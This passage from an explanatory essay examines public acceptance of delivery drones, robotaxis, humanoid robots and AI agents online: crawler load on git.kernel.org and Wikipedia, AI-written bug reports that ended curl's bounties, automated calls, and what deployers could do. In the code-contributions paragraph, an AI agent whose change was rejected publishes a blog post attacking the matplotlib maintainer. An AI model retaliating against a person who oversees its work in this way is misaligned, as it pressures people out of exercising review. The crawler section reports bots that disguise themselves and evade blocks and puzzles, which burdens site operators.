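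| German model of drone delivery, 2020 | Noise, stress, blocked sky | Inside the measure of attitude | Attitude to drone delivery | No |
| Saravanos and colleagues, 2022 | None | Perceived risk of using the robots | Intention to use the robots | Not required |
| GrowSF, 2025 | None reported | Only in supporters' reasons | Support for robotaxis | Yes |
| San Francisco Chronicle, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Opinion of robotaxis | Yes |

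Only the DLR survey and the EASA study measured both annoyance and perceived risk and compared how well each explained people's attitudes, and neither sampled people who lived with delivery drones. The robotaxi polls surveyed people who live with the vehicles but didn't ask the questions needed for that comparison. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people living with delivery drones or sidewalk robots about both annoyance and perceived risk. The Christiansburg survey is from 2020, and La Spata's ward survey in Chicago mainly asked whether residents wanted more robots.

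### What direct experience changes

Opinions formed before the machines arrive may be a poor guide to opinions afterward, and the DLR survey hints at how the two differ. The respondents who had some experience with drones, privately or at work (about 47%), worried less than the others about damage and injury and about transport safety. But the odds of worrying about noise were 1.45 times as high among people who had heard a drone as among those who hadn't, which would mean 59% instead of 50%, for example. Eißfeldt and End point out in *Sound, noise, annoyance?* that the Christiansburg researchers also found that people who had seen or heard a drone were more likely to mention noise as a drawback.

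If experience lowers fear and raises concern about noise, surveys of inexperienced people underestimate how much nuisance matters to neighbors. The claim about people may therefore do better in a proper test than it did in the DLR survey. The evidence is thin, though, because the result on noise was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). Many people with experience had presumably flown a drone for fun, so they are a poor proxy for people who live below a delivery route. Men were also more likely to have experience, and less likely to worry whether or not they had it.

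The change in San Francisco was larger and took longer. Opposition to robotaxis there fell from 51% to 29% in under two years, while people saw far more of them. The unfamiliarity explanation predicts this drop, but the annoyance explanation does so only if the cars also became less of a nuisance. They may have, as Cruise was gone by 2025. The polls came before the power cut of December 2025 and the incidents of 2026, and the Chronicle's question was too different from theirs to show whether support has fallen since.

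Using a service and living around it can also push opinion in different directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during 2026 while more of them would consider riding with it. A survey that asked only about use would have missed the decline. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a study of travelers in places where autonomous taxis are fully in operation, found that about 66% agreed the taxis were safe to use. Its model explains who adopts the taxis, so it can't explain the opinions of other road users, such as a cyclist stuck behind one.

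Information can change opinions too, at least for a while. At the end of the DLR interview, about 20% of respondents said the 20-minute conversation had made them more positive about drones, and 8% said more negative. Eißfeldt and End recommend balanced information to build acceptance. But only 3.8% of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part, and people willing to talk about drones for 20 minutes may be easier to interest than others. Nobody has shown that the effect would last through a month of hourly flights over people's gardens.

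### From attitudes to restrictions

Even a model that predicted attitudes perfectly would not predict restrictions. San Francisco's polls and California's decisions have moved in opposite directions. In August 2023 the state let Cruise and Waymo expand, and a month later 51% of the city's voters opposed driverless cars. By 2026, more than twice as many voters liked the cars as disliked them, and that November the state barred Waymo from its freeways. State officials were responding to incidents, and the city's voters had no say in either decision.

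Local restrictions depend on a few people who care enough to act. A poll of 800 people in a city of 800,000 includes one resident in 1,000, so if a charging lot disturbs 500 people, the poll will probably include one of them or none. Researchers therefore have to sample by distance from the hub, lot or route, and include many more nearby residents than a citywide poll would. They should also ask what each person has done, such as signing a petition or speaking at a hearing, because someone who is mildly opposed and someone who has hired a lawyer may both choose "strongly oppose".

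No published study seems to have linked measured exposure, meaning the flights or stops near each home, to residents' annoyance, their perceived risk and a council's or regulator's later decision to restrict the service. Researchers have collected all of these data, but in separate studies. The study that used bedroom microphones in Cologne and Bonn measured exposure and annoyance but didn't cover a decision, and the DLR survey covered neither exposure nor a decision.

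Chicago could still provide a test if its council votes on extending the robot pilot. Before the vote, a researcher could survey residents of all 50 wards, asking separately about obstruction and injury, and match the answers to the robots' stops. The researcher could then compare the answers with each council member's vote. Wards that have never had the robots would be a comparison group, since their residents' opinions could only come from expectation and the news. The result would probably be only suggestive, because 50 votes is a small sample and council members also answer to restaurants, unions and the mayor.

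## AI agents in shared spaces, online and on the street

People also have to deal online with machines they never asked for. An *AI agent* is software that carries out multi-step tasks for whoever runs it, with little supervision. Agents and simpler automated programs read websites, report bugs, propose software changes and make phone calls, and other people have to pay for the servers, check the reports and answer the phone.

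As with drones and robots on the street, much of the burden of AI agents online falls on people who don't use them. These people often have nobody to complain to, since the sender of a program can stay hidden. Frequency is a bigger problem online, because running a program a million times costs far less than flying a drone a million times. Website owners can opt out more easily, because they can block a visitor without asking a state agency or the FAA, and so can restrict a nuisance within days. Caution causes less trouble online, because a program that stops to wait for instructions usually delays only the person who sent it.

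### Crawlers

Crawlers are programs that copy websites, often to collect text for training AI models. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports their effect on git.kernel.org, which publishes the source code of the Linux operating system and every past change to it. The site gets about 6 million requests a day for individual changes, and Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2% are legitimate. Of its 90 processor cores, 14 to 16 do nothing but prepare pages for crawlers, more than all legitimate use requires.

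Most of that work is useless even to the crawlers. The main version of Linux has about 1.48 million changes and the site hosts 922 variants of it, which makes about 1.36 billion pages. Nearly all of them are duplicates, and anyone can download the whole history with one command.

At first the crawlers identified themselves, and the site blocked them. Later they were disguised as ordinary browsers and spread across millions of home and mobile connections. Each connection made four or five requests and never returned, so blocking its address achieved nothing.

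The site then made every visitor's browser solve a puzzle before loading a page. The browser had to guess strings until one produced a *hash*, a scrambled number, that started with four zeros. Each digit has a 1 in 16 chance of being zero, so this took about 65,536 (16⁴) guesses. The crawlers gave up for a few months and then started solving it. Ryabitsev's team raised the requirement to five zeros, about a million guesses, which took a few seconds on a phone and made it uncomfortably warm. The crawlers eventually solved that too, and about a third of all requests now get through.

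The puzzle takes too little computing power to deter them. Assuming a core makes 10 million guesses a second, two million solutions a day at a million guesses each would keep about 2.4 cores busy. The site uses at least 14 cores to answer. A puzzle six times harder would only match the site's computing load, and human visitors would have to solve it too. The site is now switching off features that need a lot of computing power, at least for anonymous visitors.

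Wikipedia has a similar problem. The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download its images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of crawlers. According to slides by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures describe the same traffic, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive. Crawlers cause more of the expensive traffic because they read unpopular pages too, while people mostly read popular ones, which the foundation keeps as ready-made copies.

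Small sites have fewer people to fight off bots. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a database of charitable donors that served 214 pages to bots for every page a human loaded. Its owner blocked Amazon's AI search crawler, which had been reading 117,000 pages a day and had never sent the site a visitor.

Blocking bots can hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. More than 340 American local news sites now limit the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves copies of web pages, according to Techdirt. Large publishers had started doing this because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive. In another article, Techdirt argues that journalists, researchers and price-comparison services depend on the same automated access, while acknowledging that AI bots can knock sites offline.

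### Bug reports and code changes

Handling a false bug report takes much more work than serving a page request. The free data-transfer program curl used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* says the project received seven reports within 16 hours and 20 in the first weeks of 2026. That is far fewer than 6 million page requests, but someone who knows the code has to read each report and try to reproduce the flaw.

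The reward made weak reports worth sending. A report is worth sending when the reward multiplied by the chance that the report is valid is greater than the cost of writing it. If an AI model cuts that cost to 50 cents and the reward is $1,000, a report with one chance in 1,000 of being valid is worth sending. If checking each such report takes an hour, the project spends 1,000 hours on average for each valid one.

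Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried milder measures before ending the project's bug bounties. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The bounties ended in January 2026, and the project blamed "overload and abuse" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

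Stenberg did not object to AI as such. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. But good reports also take work, because someone has to check each one and write a fix.

Some software projects have also restricted code contributions. In January 2026 the drawing tool tldraw started automatically closing code changes from outside contributors, citing a surge of AI-written ones. A month later Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the charting library matplotlib, rejected a change from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping. The agent's owner was anonymous, so Shambaugh could not complain to them.

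### Automated calls

In the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the US Congress found that people considered automated calls "a nuisance and an invasion of privacy", whatever the message. The Act requires consent for most automated calls to mobile phones and for automated sales calls to homes, and lets people sue for $500 per illegal call. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act, a few weeks after a fake of President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters to skip a primary. Concern about deception thus helped extend limits meant for nuisance calls to AI voices. The number of AI calls is hard to measure because the people who answer often can't tell that the voice is AI.

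| Case | Restriction | Stated ground | Who else the restriction affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| git.kernel.org | Blocked addresses, puzzles, fewer features | Workload | Visitors on phones, anonymous users |
| Local news sites | Limits on the Internet Archive | Fear that AI companies will take articles | Readers of old news |
| curl | No more rewards | Workload and abuse | Honest researchers |
| tldraw | No outside code changes | Workload | Human contributors |
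| Automated calls | Consent, $500 per illegal call | Nuisance and privacy | Businesses with harmless recorded messages |

Workload is the most common reason these owners give. This supports the nuisance explanation more clearly than the drone cases do, because the owners could act on any reason they liked and no lawyer had to steer them toward a permitted one. But the workload also creates some danger, since a flood of false security reports can delay the response to a real one, much as a stopped robotaxi can delay an ambulance.

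### Where fear may matter more

Agents can also do serious harm online. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

A count of lost permissions would miss most of the harm from attacks, because attackers never had permission to lose. It would therefore make nuisance look more important online than it is. Fear of attacks can also lead site owners to block harmless agents. Owners often can't tell a program that compares prices from one that is looking for a way in, so blocking both is the safe choice.

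Slovic's scales suggest that people are likely to fear online agents more than sidewalk robots. Anyone can see that a sidewalk robot is small and slow, but a break-in by an online agent is hard to observe, may take months to be discovered and can affect thousands of people at once. Volunteers who run websites and software projects will probably keep basing their decisions on workload, while governments and banks act mainly on the danger.

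### Humanoid and patrol robots

Humanoid robots are so new on the street that most disputes about them come from single incidents, not repeated nuisance. In March 2026 a woman in Macau was looking at her phone when she noticed a robot right behind her. It never touched her, but she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* explains that the robot could not get around her and frightened her by waiting behind her. Despite that headline, police said they had not seized the robot and had only reminded its operator to avoid causing "danger or alarm".

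Other incidents were more serious. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a robot that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. In Cologne that October, police seized a robot after two young men allegedly used it to grope a 16-year-old girl while streaming online. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) reports that investigators were checking whether the men had steered it live or programmed it in advance. Either way, the people controlling the robot caused the harm. Koebler's *There’s Nothing Mysterious or Unusual About the Viral German Sexual Harassment Robot* (2026) blames livestreamers who harassed a woman to get attention.

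San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, acted before humanoid robots were common there. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) describes a unanimous vote in August for permits and emergency kill switches, but the resolution only tells staff to draft an ordinance, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the resolution's sponsor, Ray Mueller, argued that the robots could be unpredictable, interfere with evacuations and take service jobs. He also wanted permit fees to pay for equipment to fight battery fires. Of the concerns raised, only disability access resembles a nuisance. Like Atlanta's ban on armed police robots, which Ritchie covered, the resolution responds to expected harm.

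Humanoid robots may not yet be capable enough to annoy many people. *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that six humanoids completed 1,730 tasks in a 24-hour trial at a Shanghai convenience store, or about one every five minutes each, and that two of the six failed their assessment. Hangzhou has had 15 humanoids directing traffic since May, but human officers still handle enforcement (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*).

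Some objections have little to do with nuisance or danger. Some residents of Pleasanton, California, wanted limits on the data collected by robots that survey their streets (Trujano, *Group of Pleasanton residents seek stronger data privacy restrictions*, 2026). A New York school's plan for an AI-powered robot named Sally fell through amid outrage before the robot arrived (The Star, *Sally the robot was coming to a New York school*, 2026).

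Operators often withdraw patrol robots because they aren't useful enough. Proof News, in an article published with 404 Media, found at least 21 American deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. New York's police withdrew one from the Times Square subway station in early 2024 after about five months. Dublin, Ohio, retired its parking-garage robot in May 2026 because it no longer met the city's needs, and added gate arms and mirrors there, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*. Counting these withdrawals as a loss of public acceptance would overstate the opposition.

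### What a deployer could do

Limiting the number of flights or web requests before complaints begin has the best evidence. In the listening experiments, more flybys meant more annoyance even at the same total sound energy, and the Dublin resident who had ignored Manna's drones started to mind when they came more often. A company that waits for complaints may therefore already have exceeded the level its neighbors would have accepted. Online, a limit can cost almost nothing. Simon Willison, a software developer, sees "really no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia when it offers bulk downloads. A drone company has no similar alternative, and a limit low enough to avoid complaints might not bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of the launch site.

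A deployer should also measure the burden on non-users, since customer ratings don't measure existence acceptance. It should measure where the burden is worst, for example by counting flights over the nearest house, minutes a robot spends blocking a narrow path, or hours a volunteer spends checking reports. There's no direct evidence that measuring reduces opposition, and a poorly chosen measure can mislead. Manna's noise study used a daily average, which reassured the company but didn't establish what people beside a busy hub would hear.

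An opt-out should help because people find the same noise more annoying when they can't control it. The phone rules show that the law can require consent and opt-outs, but these protections work only if callers obey. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but many crawlers now ignore it. On the street, an opt-out can also shift the nuisance to someone else, since drones that avoid one house have to fly over another.

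People most need to reach a human when something is blocked or broken, as San Francisco's firefighters found with stalled robotaxis. An agent that files bug reports also needs an owner who answers, and Shambaugh had no owner to contact.

Identifying agents is difficult because honest operators can be put at a disadvantage. Kernel.org blocked the first crawlers, which gave their names, so disguised crawlers got more pages. Voluntary labels will probably fail for the same reason, as curl's declarations did. China is moving toward rules that would apply to everyone. Its science ministry's guidelines call for visible markers on intelligent robots and ways for people to take control, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). A separate draft standard would require humanoids to disclose that they are robots and carry a tamper-proof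 identifier, so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible (Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). In a case like Cologne's, the identifier would be more useful than the label if the owners had walked away.

Sharing the benefits would make the split between customers and neighbors fairer. In the earlier hypothetical example of a drone site with 20,000 customers and 200 neighbors, a yearly fee of $10 per customer would compensate every neighbor in full and still leave the customers better off. Online, search engines used to send websites visitors in return for reading their pages, but AI crawlers send far fewer. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, estimates that Anthropic's crawlers read about 3,000 pages for each visitor they send back, while PatronView's owner measured 35,000. Anthropic has offered open-source projects access to its latest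 model through the Linux Foundation, which could help volunteers check reports.

Offering payment can reduce support, though. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the question included compensation. People dread nuclear waste far more than a drone hub, and they may accept money for lost sleep more readily than for a risk to their lives. Asking neighbors what they want, instead of naming a sum, would avoid some of the problem.

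### When less annoyance hides a risk

A critic could object that this advice teaches companies to keep the public quiet, when annoyance sometimes reveals a fault. San Francisco's list of blocked streets was the best public evidence of how often robotaxis got confused, because the companies' own figures were blacked out. If the cars had always pulled into side streets, residents would have had fewer complaints but would also have known less about the software. Making machines less of a nuisance can also make them more dangerous, as happened with Uber's delayed braking and Cruise's rule about pulling over.

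The crawlers are an online example of this. They spread their requests over millions of home internet connections, which made each visitor look harmless but did not reduce the total load. A site owner who judged them by complaints about individual addresses would think the problem had gone away.

The objection is weaker where the annoyance doesn't give a useful warning. Neighbors learned nothing about how Waymo's cars drove from hearing them honk at one another in a parking lot, and a drone with a quieter rotor isn't more likely to fall. Annoyance is also a poor warning of some of the worst risks, since a careful intruder makes no noise. So a company can remove the honking without hiding anything, but it should publish its stops, near misses and failures before it makes them harder to notice. China's planned standards for humanoids include one on data recording, which could preserve evidence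 of such events, though outsiders would need access to the recordings to check a company's account.
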